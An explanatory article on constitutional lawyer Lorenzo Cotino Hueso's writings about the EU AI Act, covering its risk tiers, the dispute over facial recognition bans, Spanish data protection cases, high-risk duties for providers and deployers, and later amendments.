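# Lorenzo Cotino Hueso on the EU AI Act and its risk-based approach

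## Cotino's writings on the Act and his account of its risk model

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023. It entered into force in August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages. The Act follows a risk-based approach, placing greater duties on AI systems whose uses lawmakers consider more dangerous. Most duties fall on the provider, the firm or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, such as a hospital or employer, which uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting.

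Lorenzo Cotino Hueso holds a chair of constitutional law at the University of Valencia and has written about the Act since it was a proposal. He was a judge of the Valencian high court from 2000 to 2019. His research covers freedom on the internet, digital government and, more recently, automated decisions and algorithmic discrimination. By 2024 he had written 13 books and 184 scholarly articles or chapters. He later became president of the AEPD, the Spanish data protection agency. The works discussed here are scholarship he signed as a professor, not official acts of the agency.

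On 2 July 2021, about ten weeks after the Commission published its draft of the Act, the legal newspaper *Diario La Ley* published an article on it by Cotino and five co-authors (Castillo, Salazar, Benjamins, Cumbreras and Esteban). The article's full title, as cited by Loza Corera (2025) in *Análisis de la propuesta de Reglamento europeo de inteligencia artificial*, describes it as a "constructive critical analysis" of the text. In 2022 Cotino published an article in the journal *El Cronista* on facial recognition and biometric data, with a subtitle to the effect that it is better to regulate well than to ban badly, and a book chapter on how to guarantee fundamental rights against the social and collective effects of AI.

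Cotino Hueso's main account of the finished law, *Desentrañando el Reglamento de inteligencia artificial de la Unión Europea* (2024), condenses some 106,000 words of legislation into a 26-page guide. He was writing in late summer, since he cites a UNESCO paper of 16 August and treats a 5 September signing ceremony as still to come. He circulated the guide for teaching before the proof stage, and it still contains some article and annex numbers from earlier drafts of the Act. For example, he at one point places the list of EU product laws in Annex II, though the final Act has it in Annex I, and he cites Article 59 for the national authorities that Article 70 now covers. Earlier that year he had circulated a machine translation into Spanish of the European Parliament's *Propuesta de Reglamento por el que se establecen normas armonizadas*, the compromise text that came out of the negotiations.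 In December 2024 he adapted the guide for an Argentine law journal as *Aproximación y claves del Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial de la Unión Europea* (Cotino Hueso, 2024).

The largest of these projects is the *Tratado*, a treatise on the Act that he edited with Pere Simón Castellano and that Aranzadi published in 2024. Its eight parts, written by 34 authors, cover the law by theme, from the international setting and the Act's scope to supervision, penalties and complaints. When he presented the book, Cotino Hueso remarked that few people know the Act well despite the excess of literature on the subject.

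### The tiers

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Lawmakers sorted most uses into risk categories in advance, so nobody has to work out that combination for each system to find out which duties apply. Spanish commentary on the 2021 proposal compared the result to a traffic light. Cotino does not use the comparison in his guide, but it fits his account there.

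Red stands for the practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Amber stands for high-risk systems, which providers may sell once they meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs a third-party check under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and border control. Cotino Hueso counts up to 25 purposes there. He warns that the line between red and amber is sometimes hard to draw, because many uses that are exempt from a ban become high-risk instead.

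Green, the widest category, covers all other systems. Cotino heads his account of the whole model with the claim that the EU wants to regulate only the most dangerous AI. Systems outside the regulated groups, he writes, will have no obligations under the Act, although other laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, still apply to them. Their providers can voluntarily adopt some of the high-risk requirements through codes of conduct. His claim about obligations is slightly too broad for the text published in 2024, because Article 4 requires providers and deployers of AI systems to make sure their staff understand AI well enough, whatever the system's risk.

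Two further sets of rules do not fit neatly into the three colours. One is Article 50, which sets transparency duties. Cotino Hueso treats the systems it covers as a special type with their own rules. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic content so that others can detect its origin by technical means. Deployers must tell people when they expose them to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must disclose deepfakes. These duties add to the high-risk rules, so one system can fall under both. Cotino's summary differs from the final article in two ways. He lists creative and satirical works among the exceptions to the deepfake rule, but Article 50 still requires disclosure for them, in a form that does not spoil the work. He also leaves out the duty to disclose some AI-generated text that informs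 the public on matters of public interest.

The other set concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Their providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. High-impact capabilities are presumed once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps).

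Cotino Hueso describes the rules on general-purpose models as a product of the final phase of negotiations, after ChatGPT had appeared. How strict they should be was a major dispute, with Germany, France and Italy opposing the countries that wanted stricter rules. The outcome was what he calls a hybrid model. The Act otherwise classifies systems by their intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, so lawmakers used a measure of computing effort instead. Cotino says little about this change, and he often writes "systems" where the Act's duties apply to models.

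### Prevention by design and the law of product safety

Cotino's case for the risk model starts from the maxim that prevention is better than cure. He wants ethical and legal compliance built into AI from the design stage, and invokes Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and Lawrence Lessig, the American legal scholar who argued that software code regulates behaviour much as law does. In law, this idea is called proactive responsibility, or accountability. Those who build a system must look for risks beforehand, take measures against them and be able to prove they have done so. He observes that continental European law is only beginning to recognise this approach, which came from English-speaking countries, though it already works in environmental law and in the gender-impact studies that accompany Spanish legislation.

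The alternative, waiting until people complain or sue, works badly when harm is spread over many people. If a recruitment program marks down applicants from certain districts, each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal and may never learn that a program played a part. Finding the pattern requires testing the system as a whole, ideally before any employer uses it. Cotino's 2022 chapter deals with this kind of harm. Its title calls for a "new paradigm" in the face of AI's social and collective impact, and he cites the chapter in the guide to support proactive responsibility.

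Lawmakers chose product safety law as the means of prevention, partly because EU powers are limited. The Union has no general competence to harmonise the protection of fundamental rights, but it can remove obstacles to trade within the internal market. The Act therefore borrows the New Legislative Framework, two regulations and a decision that set common rules for marketing, assessing and monitoring products in the EU.

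The provider of the recruitment program first finds the program's purpose in Annex III, then sets up risk management and the other required measures and documents them. If the program follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard whose reference the Commission has published for this purpose, it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Before the program goes on sale, it undergoes a conformity assessment to check that it satisfies the Act. For recruitment tools, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The provider then signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. Once the program is in use, the provider must keep monitoring it. The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems on the market, can order corrections or a withdrawal.

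Cotino Hueso admits that jurists, himself included, "are not very familiar" with this model. This matters in practice because a constitutional lawyer who wants to know how the Act protects an applicant from discrimination has to look for much of the answer in technical standards, which were still being drafted when Cotino Hueso wrote. This kind of prevention also depends on the quality of the self-assessment, because in most Annex III cases no outsider examines the system before it reaches the market.

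### Two critics of the model

Martin Ebers, a member of the Robotics and AI Law Society, agrees with Cotino that risk is the right basis for AI law, but argues that the Act applies the idea inconsistently. He says it considers almost only possible harm and never requires a general weighing of harm against benefit. He contrasts it with the EU's regulation on medical devices, which allows manufacturers to justify a device's risks by its benefits. An opaque diagnostic model may detect disease more accurately than a transparent one, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows that gain in accuracy to justify the opacity.

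Cotino's argument does not answer this objection. The maxim about prevention gives a reason to act early, but it cannot determine how much risk is worth accepting for a better diagnosis. Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify what the provider should weigh it against. Cotino ends his guide by saying that it will become clear in the coming years whether the Act will hold back European AI or make Europe a leader in AI that is ethical by design.

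Cotino has a stronger answer to Ebers on classification. Ebers objects that Annex III classifies systems in advance by type, without assessing the particular case. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall within a high-risk area, and its provider then has to show that it is not high-risk. But developers need to know their duties before they begin if they are to prevent harm at the design stage, and a published list lets them do so. Letting providers decide from scratch whether their systems are dangerous would leave the decision to those with the most to gain from a lenient answer. The list also allows some flexibility. As Cotino notes, the Commission can add or remove uses, and a provider can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural task if it documents its reasons and registers the system.

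This defence is weakest at the low-risk end of the scale. Ebers points to health software that does not legally count as a medical device, and so may escape the high-risk rules and still hurt patients. Cotino's own case for prevention counts against the green tier here, because it also applies to systems that are not on the high-risk list.

Ebers also raises an objection closer to Cotino's field, that risk assessment works with degrees and averages, while a fundamental right is either respected or violated. He adds that a grave injury to a few people can disappear when risk is calculated for society as a whole. Cotino considers it a merit that guarantees increase in proportion to impact. Assessing risk collectively makes discrimination easier to detect, as the recruitment example suggests, but it is poorly suited to deciding what a single applicant is owed. Prevention therefore provides only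 part of the protection, and individual remedies have to provide the rest.

In *The AI Act* (2025), Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian scholar of impact assessment, attributes the Act's shape to politics, calling it a "realpolitik compromise". He argues that legal systems have usually been lenient towards young technologies, from steam power to the early internet, and have tightened the rules once safety became cheaper. The EU had a further reason for leniency, because its own AI firms were weak and regulation was its main means of influencing an industry that foreign companies dominate. In his account, the resulting law mitigates risk without setting principles to guide AI development. The GDPR does set principles, such as data minimisation, and makes each organisation assess the risk of its own processing.

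Cotino singles out Mantelero's work on impact assessment for praise, and Mantelero contributed to the treatise, but they disagree about how the ethical debate relates to the Act. Cotino traces the Act's risk model back through a 2020 White Paper to the ethics guidelines and self-assessment list of the Commission's expert group. Mantelero puts the ethical debate among the "solutions left behind", and thinks conformity assessment replaced the attempt to shape AI around human values.

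The final text supports Mantelero on this point. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for an article of general principles for all AI systems, but the final Act has no such article, and the expert group's principles appear only in a recital, as non-binding. Some of his other criticisms fit the final Act less well because he was working from drafts available before September 2023. He criticised a plan to make providers send authorities a reasoned notification whenever they thought a listed system was not high-risk, but the final Act requires them to document and register that judgement instead. He also overstates the contrast with the GDPR when he says it keeps high-risk processing off the market. Article 36 of the GDPR requires an organisation to consult the supervisory authority if a high risk remains, but does not automatically ban the processing.

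Cotino's case for prevention is compatible with the charge of compromise, since a law can prevent harm even if industrial policy helped to set its limits. His own account of the bargaining over general-purpose models supports the charge. For the principles missing from the Act, he looks to the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which in his phrase brings a lyrical dimension to the Act's technical prose.

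## Prohibited practices and the dispute over facial recognition

Article 5 contains the Act's outright bans. The text published in 2024 prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to similar effect
- scoring people on their behaviour or character, where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context
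- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation
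- live remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by comparing faces or other bodily traits with a database) in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, outside certain exceptions

In his guide, Cotino Hueso insists that lawyers read this list together with Annex III, and he cites law enforcement as an area where the line between banned and high-risk uses can be unclear. For example, Article 5 bans police programs that predict a person's likelihood of offending solely from a profile, while Annex III classifies programs that make the same prediction, but not solely from a profile, as high-risk. Adding an old arrest record to the profile might move a program from banned to high-risk, and neither text specifies how much weight the extra evidence must carry.

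Cotino Hueso's guide also leaves out a condition of the Act's exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime. Under the Act, that assessment must already be based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

### The "false prohibition"

Facial recognition was the most disputed item on the list. In 2022, while the Act was still a draft, Cotino Hueso argued in *Sistemas de inteligencia artificial con reconocimiento facial y datos biométricos* that it is better to regulate well than to ban badly. He still thought the technology endangered practically every constitutional right, and he cited the case of Guillermo Ibarrola, who spent six days in detention after a camera network in Buenos Aires mistook him for a fugitive.

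Cotino Hueso objected that the Commission's 2021 proposal banned remote identification only if it was live, took place somewhere open to the public and served law enforcement. Police could therefore film a demonstration and match the faces afterwards. Workplaces, prisons and border control zones did not count as open to the public. Supermarkets, stadiums and schools could scan visitors for their own security if they were not acting for the police, and shops could do so for marketing. The Act did not apply to defence or intelligence.

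Even uses still covered by the ban were allowed if a judge or an independent administrative authority approved them beforehand. The permitted purposes included finding victims, preventing terrorist attacks and tracing suspects in crimes punishable by more than three years in prison, or five in some cases. Cotino Hueso found these purposes rather broad and called the result a false prohibition that began with "no means no" and ended with "yes, we can".

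Cotino conceded that the label is a little unfair to the draft, because a ban with exceptions still makes the practice exceptional. Courts should therefore examine more strictly whether the practice is necessary and whether the law permitting it is good enough. He rejected outright only extreme uses, such as those he attributed to China.

Cotino Hueso was more worried about systems that read emotions or sort people into categories from their biometric data. The proposal did not ban these systems and generally did not classify them as high-risk. It mostly required only that people be told when they were being used. Data protection law was also lenient, because biometric data receive special protection only when someone uses them to identify a person. He wanted lawmakers to classify such systems as high-risk or, in some cases, ban them.

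### The missing national law

A system that falls outside the ban must still comply with data protection law. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people, with exceptions, but most of the exceptions that could cover these systems depend on a specific law. Police work comes under Directive (EU) 2016/680, the GDPR's counterpart for criminal matters. Its Article 10 allows such processing only when it is strictly necessary and has proper safeguards. The police normally also need authorisation in EU or national law, because the alternatives, protecting someone's vital interests or using data the person has plainly made public, are narrow.

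According to Cotino Hueso, neither the GDPR nor the AI Act supplies that authorisation. Classifying a system as high-risk sets conditions for it but gives nobody permission to process faces. He pointed out that several uses listed in Annex III were illegal when he wrote, and he wanted the Act to be clearer about this. The final text is clearer. Under Recital 63, high-risk status should not be taken as proof that a use is lawful, and the Act generally provides no legal basis for processing personal data.

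Each system therefore needs a law that names the use and sets its limits. Cotino drew this standard partly from the Spanish Constitutional Court's judgment 76/2019, which requires a statute that restricts data protection to contain the compensating safeguards itself. He had joined the request that led the Spanish ombudsman to bring the case.

Spain's Organic Law 7/2021, which transposed the police directive, failed Cotino Hueso's test. He called it practically a "cut and paste" of the directive. In May 2022 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued guidelines that support his view. The Board considers that a national law that merely repeats the directive's Article 10 cannot authorise biometric processing.

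Other Spanish lawyers disagreed. Freire Montero (2022), a public prosecutor, argued in *El reconocimiento facial como instrumento de investigación y prevención del delito* that the organic law does give facial recognition legal backing. The law's wording gives his view some support. Jiménez López, Planchadell Gargallo and Villacampa Estiarte (2026) point out in *Análisis jurídico del uso de la inteligencia artificial en el reconocimiento* that Article 13 adds two paragraphs to the directive's wording. One expressly lets the competent authorities process biometric data to identify people when preventing or investigating crime. The other strengthens the safeguards for minors and for people whose legal capacity a court has modified.

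"Cut and paste" is therefore an exaggeration, but Cotino still has the better argument. The added permission does not specify which crimes justify facial recognition, where police may use it, how long they may keep the data or who must approve its use. Jiménez López and colleagues reach the same conclusion and propose a new organic law to settle these questions. They think existing law might let police compare a suspect's image with known faces without a judge's approval, but this is a much more limited use than scanning a crowd.

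Cotino Hueso suggested that Parliament could set requirements and safeguards for each category of use in one general statute. The law authorising a particular system could then refer to them, so legislators would not have to start afresh for every camera. He thought that the lack of such legislation left citizens without guarantees and deprived the police, hospitals and schools of uses that might be justified.

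### A station and a supermarket

Suppose police install cameras in a railway station and compare every passenger's face in real time with a list of wanted people. The ban in the 2024 Act covers this because the station is open to the public and the purpose is law enforcement.

An exception may apply when the police are searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people. It may also apply when they are acting against a specific, imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may search for a suspect only if the crime is listed in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, so they could not search for everyone with an outstanding warrant. They would also need approval from a court or an independent authority, and would have to limit the time, the place and the people they search for. In an emergency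 they may begin without approval, but must request it within 24 hours.

If the search is allowed, the system is high-risk under Annex III and must meet the duties for high-risk systems and comply with data protection law. Jiménez López and colleagues stress that, for live police identification, the Act takes precedence over Article 10 of the directive, so the police cannot use the directive to get round the Act's limits. Article 5 of the Act also requires a national law with detailed rules before anyone can authorise such a search. If Cotino is right about Organic Law 7/2021, Spanish police could not rely on that law even to look for the child.

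A Welsh case shows how much the quality of that law matters. South Wales Police scanned crowds at certain events, compared the faces with a watch list and deleted the data of anyone who did not match. An officer checked each alert before acting. Jiménez López and colleagues consider that the AI Act would not allow this practice. The High Court accepted it in 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in 2020, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. Cotino objects to the Spanish law on much the same grounds.

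Mercadona, Spain's largest supermarket chain, scanned customers in some of its shops to detect people whom a court had ordered to stay away. Article 5 does not ban this practice, because the shop is protecting itself and not acting for the police. The shop therefore needs no exception, and the Act does not require a judge's approval. The system is high-risk, because Annex III also covers remote biometric identification by private bodies. This classification has little effect for now. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July 2026 moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

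That leaves data protection law, under which Mercadona lost twice. The AEPD imposed a heavy penalty. In February 2021 the Barcelona provincial court also refused to let the company use the system against two people convicted of robbery, in a decision that Jiménez López and colleagues describe. The court considered the measure disproportionate because it served a private interest and exposed every customer to biometric processing without consent. Mercadona argued that the system took 0.3 seconds and immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match, but the judges held that it breached privacy however fast it worked.

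Courts had not always taken this view. Cotino Hueso mentioned that in 2019 a criminal court in San Sebastián accepted biometric systems in shops. He also thought a legislature might one day find an essential public interest in private use, though this would be very difficult to justify.

### The case for a broad ban

On 18 June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, published a joint opinion that went much further than the Commission's draft. They called for a general ban on AI that recognises people by their faces, gait, voice or similar traits in publicly accessible places, whatever the purpose.

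They objected to the same gaps as Cotino. Searching recordings of a protest can deter people from attending the next one as effectively as live scanning, and private security can be as intrusive as policing. They also doubted that exceptions could limit the practice, because a system looking for a few people has to process the face of everyone who walks past, and there will almost always be enough suspects at large to justify leaving it on.

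Civil society groups made similar demands through the Reclaim Your Face campaign. In October 2021 the European Parliament supported many of these demands in a resolution on AI in criminal law, which also called for a ban on using private facial recognition databases. Cities such as San Francisco and Boston had already adopted their own bans.

Cotino Hueso replied that a yes-or-no rule is of little use because the uses of facial recognition vary so widely. Unlocking a phone with one's face has little impact, while identifying an ordinary citizen at a demonstration, reconstructing their movements and keeping the data has an enormous one. He argued that the law should take into account who uses the system, where, for what purpose and for how long.

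This reply only partly answers the joint opinion, which concerned places open to the public and would not have affected the phone. His argument is stronger for uses within those places. The same cameras in the same station can help find an abducted child or record who travels to political meetings, and a general ban would prevent both. The dispute is then about whether a legislature can allow the first use without gradually allowing the second. His own evidence gives reason to doubt it, since he thought the Spanish parliament had contributed almost nothing and feared that new security laws would be passed hastily after a terrorist attack. Until a proper law exists, live police scanning in Spain would be unlawful under either his position or a ban.

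### How the 2024 text answered his complaints

| Use | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live police identification in public places | Banned, with broad exceptions | Banned, with exceptions for a shorter list of crimes |
| Police matching of recordings | High-risk | High-risk, with approval required for targeted searches |
| Private security | High-risk | High-risk |
| Identification in border control zones | High-risk | High-risk |
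| Emotion recognition | Mostly a duty to inform | Banned at work and in education, high-risk elsewhere |
| Biometric categorisation | Mostly a duty to inform | Banned for inferring certain sensitive traits, high-risk for other sensitive or protected ones |

Lawmakers went furthest on emotion recognition and categorisation, where they combined the two remedies he had suggested. The police still kept considerable freedom. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, and Jiménez López and colleagues read the ban on categorisation as not applying to criminal investigations that use lawfully acquired data. They conclude that the Act would not in itself outlaw a system like iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested lie detection on travellers. They object that the science behind such tools is weak, and that people questioned at a border may be nervous for reasons unrelated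 to lying.

The Act partly addresses his complaint about recordings. Article 26 requires investigators to get judicial or administrative approval, within 48 hours at the latest, when they use facial recognition on recordings in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person. It exempts the first identification of a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. The approval requirement is one of the high-risk duties, so the postponement affects it too. Jiménez López and colleagues write that uses outside the ban, including matching after the event, don't need such approval, but that is too broad for police searches of recordings.

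The other gaps remain, so a supermarket or a border post can still use facial recognition without breaching Article 5. In the guide, Cotino Hueso no longer speaks of a false prohibition. He calls the final rules very complex, notes that they overlap with the GDPR and refers readers to his longer 2023 chapter on that overlap. One of his sentences could mislead, because it suggests that live identification outside the exceptions simply remains subject to data protection law. That is true of a supermarket, but Article 5 forbids the police from using live identification in public places outside the exceptions.

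### Town cameras and the 2026 amendment

The question of where identification begins has since come up in Spanish town councils. On 6 October 2026 the AEPD (2026) announced that it had sent official warnings to two councils over plans for video surveillance with AI. The warnings are preventive and concern processing that has not yet started. One project includes facial detection or recognition. The other would let operators search for people by clothing, hair, sex or age group, even from a photograph.

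In the guidelines that Jiménez López and colleagues summarise, the European Data Protection Board accepts that a camera that only detects faces or silhouettes, without identifying anyone, is not necessarily a facial recognition system. A search by red coat and grey hair may also fall outside that category. A search that starts from a photograph of a particular person comes much closer to identification, even if the software never compares faces.

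The AEPD told the councils that data protection law allows AI in video surveillance with suitable safeguards, which a council must plan from the start. A council can't justify using a tool just because it is available. It needs a specific purpose and must show that the system is necessary and proportionate. This is close to what Cotino argued in 2022, though the agency had already taken a strict view of facial recognition in private security in 2019, well before he became its president.

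Lawmakers have also expanded Article 5 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on intimate images is aimed at "nudification" apps and, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), took effect on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) notes that companies that break the new rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

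The new bans also require case-by-case assessment. According to the recitals of the European Union regulation, a provider breaks them by marketing a system intended for such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. For professional users, the ban applies only if they set out to make the material. A company with a general image generator therefore has to assess its own precautions to know whether its product is legal, a kind of assessment the Act otherwise requires for high-risk systems.

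## Which systems are high-risk and who must do what

Cotino Hueso calls the requirements for high-risk systems the "heart" of the Act. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the purpose it serves.

### Products and purposes

The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product needing an outside safety check, such as a lift, or that is itself such a product. One passage in the guide treats any AI system that forms part of such a product as high-risk, which is broader than the final text. For example, software that stops a lift's doors closing on a passenger is a safety component. Software that shortens the wait is also part of the lift, but it is a safety component only if its failure could endanger someone.

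A July 2026 EU regulation made this explicit. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The regulation also removed machinery, one of Cotino's examples, from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The high-risk requirements never applied directly to aircraft, another of his examples.

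The other route to high-risk status is through Annex III. Cotino counts up to 25 purposes there, which matches the final text. They are grouped under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The Commission can add a purpose under an existing heading, but only the Parliament and the Council can add a new heading.

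### When a listed use escapes

A system with an Annex III purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. Cotino Hueso builds this influence into his definition of the category, as if someone had to prove it before the rules applied. Article 6(3) works the other way round: a listed system is high-risk unless its provider can show that it does one of the following:

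- performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a uniform format
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted letter
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating documents

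The guide gives the first three as examples but omits preparatory tasks. That exemption is the easiest to apply too broadly, since a provider can describe almost any tool that informs a decision as preparatory.

The guide also omits the main limit on all four exemptions, which is that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, as the GDPR defines it, means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as someone's performance at work, finances or behaviour. Many Annex III purposes are forms of profiling, so a reader who relied on the guide would think the exemptions are much wider than they are.

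A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons before it sells the system, and national authorities can ask to see them. In 2026 lawmakers reduced the information such providers must enter in the EU database but kept the duty to register, which they considered crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

### The requirements

The first requirement is risk management. Throughout the system's life, the provider must look for known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse it could reasonably expect. It must reduce these risks, test the system and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

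The data for training and testing must be relevant, representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete. The guide omits the words "to the best extent possible", which makes a duty of care read as a guarantee that hardly any provider could give. Cotino's reason for the rule is that rubbish data produce rubbish results. Providers must also look for bias, which can require sensitive data. A company cannot easily find out whether its system disadvantages disabled people, for example, without knowing who is disabled. A new Article 4a, which replaced an earlier provision in 2026, allows providers, and now also deployers, to process sensitive data for this purpose when other data would not be enough, under conditions such as strict access controls and deletion afterwards.

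A high-risk system also needs technical documentation, which must show the authorities how it meets the requirements, and automatic logs of its operation. Cotino Hueso stresses that investigators must be able to understand these records. The provider must supply instructions, which he compares to a good manual. They tell the deployer what the system can do, how accurate it is and which conditions of use create risks.

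Human oversight means that the people using the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that people tend to trust machines too readily, disregard its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, the guide requires one person, and possibly two, to verify each match. Article 14 requires at least two, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

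The last requirement covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must perform consistently, cope with errors and resist attacks such as tampering with its training data. Cotino suggests that technically solid systems will avoid bias and discrimination, but a system can work reliably and still mark down the same group every time. Protection against that depends more on the checks on data and risk.

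### Dividing the duties

The provider must meet these requirements and run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. It must also correct faults and report serious incidents. Cotino writes that microenterprises need no quality management system, but the 2024 text only allowed them to simplify parts of it. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises.

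The deployer is responsible for how it uses the system. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and stop using the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A personnel department that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants could therefore take on all of a provider's duties. The original supplier must then give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the supplier has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendments set out this duty in more detail, for example by requiring the supplier to disclose known limitations and failure modes.

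Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services when they use Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Cotino Hueso writes that the duty falls on deployers, "especially" public bodies and companies that provide public services. This is misleading because it suggests that the duty covers deployers in general, and the guide leaves out the credit and insurance uses.

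The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it will affect and what harm it could do them. It also sets out who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Since 2026 the deployer has been able to reuse or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment.

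### Assessment, certificates and registration

Most providers of Annex III systems assess conformity themselves. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where those are missing, common specifications adopted by the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. For AI in products such as lifts, providers follow the assessment procedure in the law on that product.

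According to Cotino, systems that pass receive a certificate from a notified body, valid for up to four years for products and five for Annex III systems. But Article 44 sets the limits at five years for products and four for Annex III systems. Most Annex III systems receive no certificate because no notified body examines them.

He also writes that high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control need no registration, but under Article 49 they must be registered in a secure section of the database that the public cannot see. Providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure register them at national level.

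### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a private company buys software that reads CVs, scores each applicant and ranks them by score. Annex III covers systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so the tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

A recruiter with 400 applications will probably read only the top of the list, so the tool's ranking influences who gets the job even though the recruiter makes the final choice. This weakens any argument by the vendor that the tool only does preparatory work. The tool also profiles applicants, because it uses personal data to evaluate how well each one would do the work. Profiling rules out every exemption, however much the recruiter decides. If the software only put the CVs into one format, the vendor could probably claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

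| Matter | Vendor (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identifies and reduces risks, tests the tool | Monitors the tool, suspends it and alerts the vendor if a risk appears |
| Data | Checks training and test data for bias | Makes sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative |
| Records | Writes the technical documentation, builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
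| Oversight | Builds in ways to question and override a ranking | Appoints recruiters with the training and authority to do so |
| Information | Supplies instructions and accuracy figures | Tells applicants about the tool, and informs staff and their representatives before using it on staff |
| Conformity | Assesses the tool, signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and registers it | No separate assessment |
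| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | None for an ordinary private company |

A town council that bought the same tool would have to make the fundamental rights impact assessment and register its use.

The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) announced on 23 September that it had sent a warning to a company considering a similar AI tool for recruitment and internal moves (*La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026). The tool would analyse CVs, assign scores and possibly prioritise candidates. The company had told its staff about it but had apparently not started using it.

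The agency applied data protection law, not the AI Act, whose duties for recruitment tools had not yet taken effect. It told the company to build data protection in from the start, assess the risks, and give candidates and staff clear information about what the tool does. If the processing could pose a high risk to people's rights, the company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before the processing starts. "High risk" here is a GDPR test and does not depend on Annex III of the AI Act. The warning is an official act of the agency, so it does not show how Cotino himself reads Article 6.

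An employer that followed the warning would already have done part of a deployer's work under the Act. The GDPR places these duties on the organisation that decides to process the data, which here is the employer rather than the vendor. Most of what the AI Act adds for applicants comes from the vendor's duties, such as testing for bias and documenting how the tool works before anyone buys it.

### Who judges the risk

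Cotino Hueso reports without objection that providers can usually assess their own systems. The legal scholars Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, consider this a basic weakness of the law. Smuha coordinated the Commission's expert group on AI, and Yeung was a member. They object that the provider decides whether a listed system is really high-risk, whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether the system meets the law's requirements, although the people who would suffer the harm might answer very differently.

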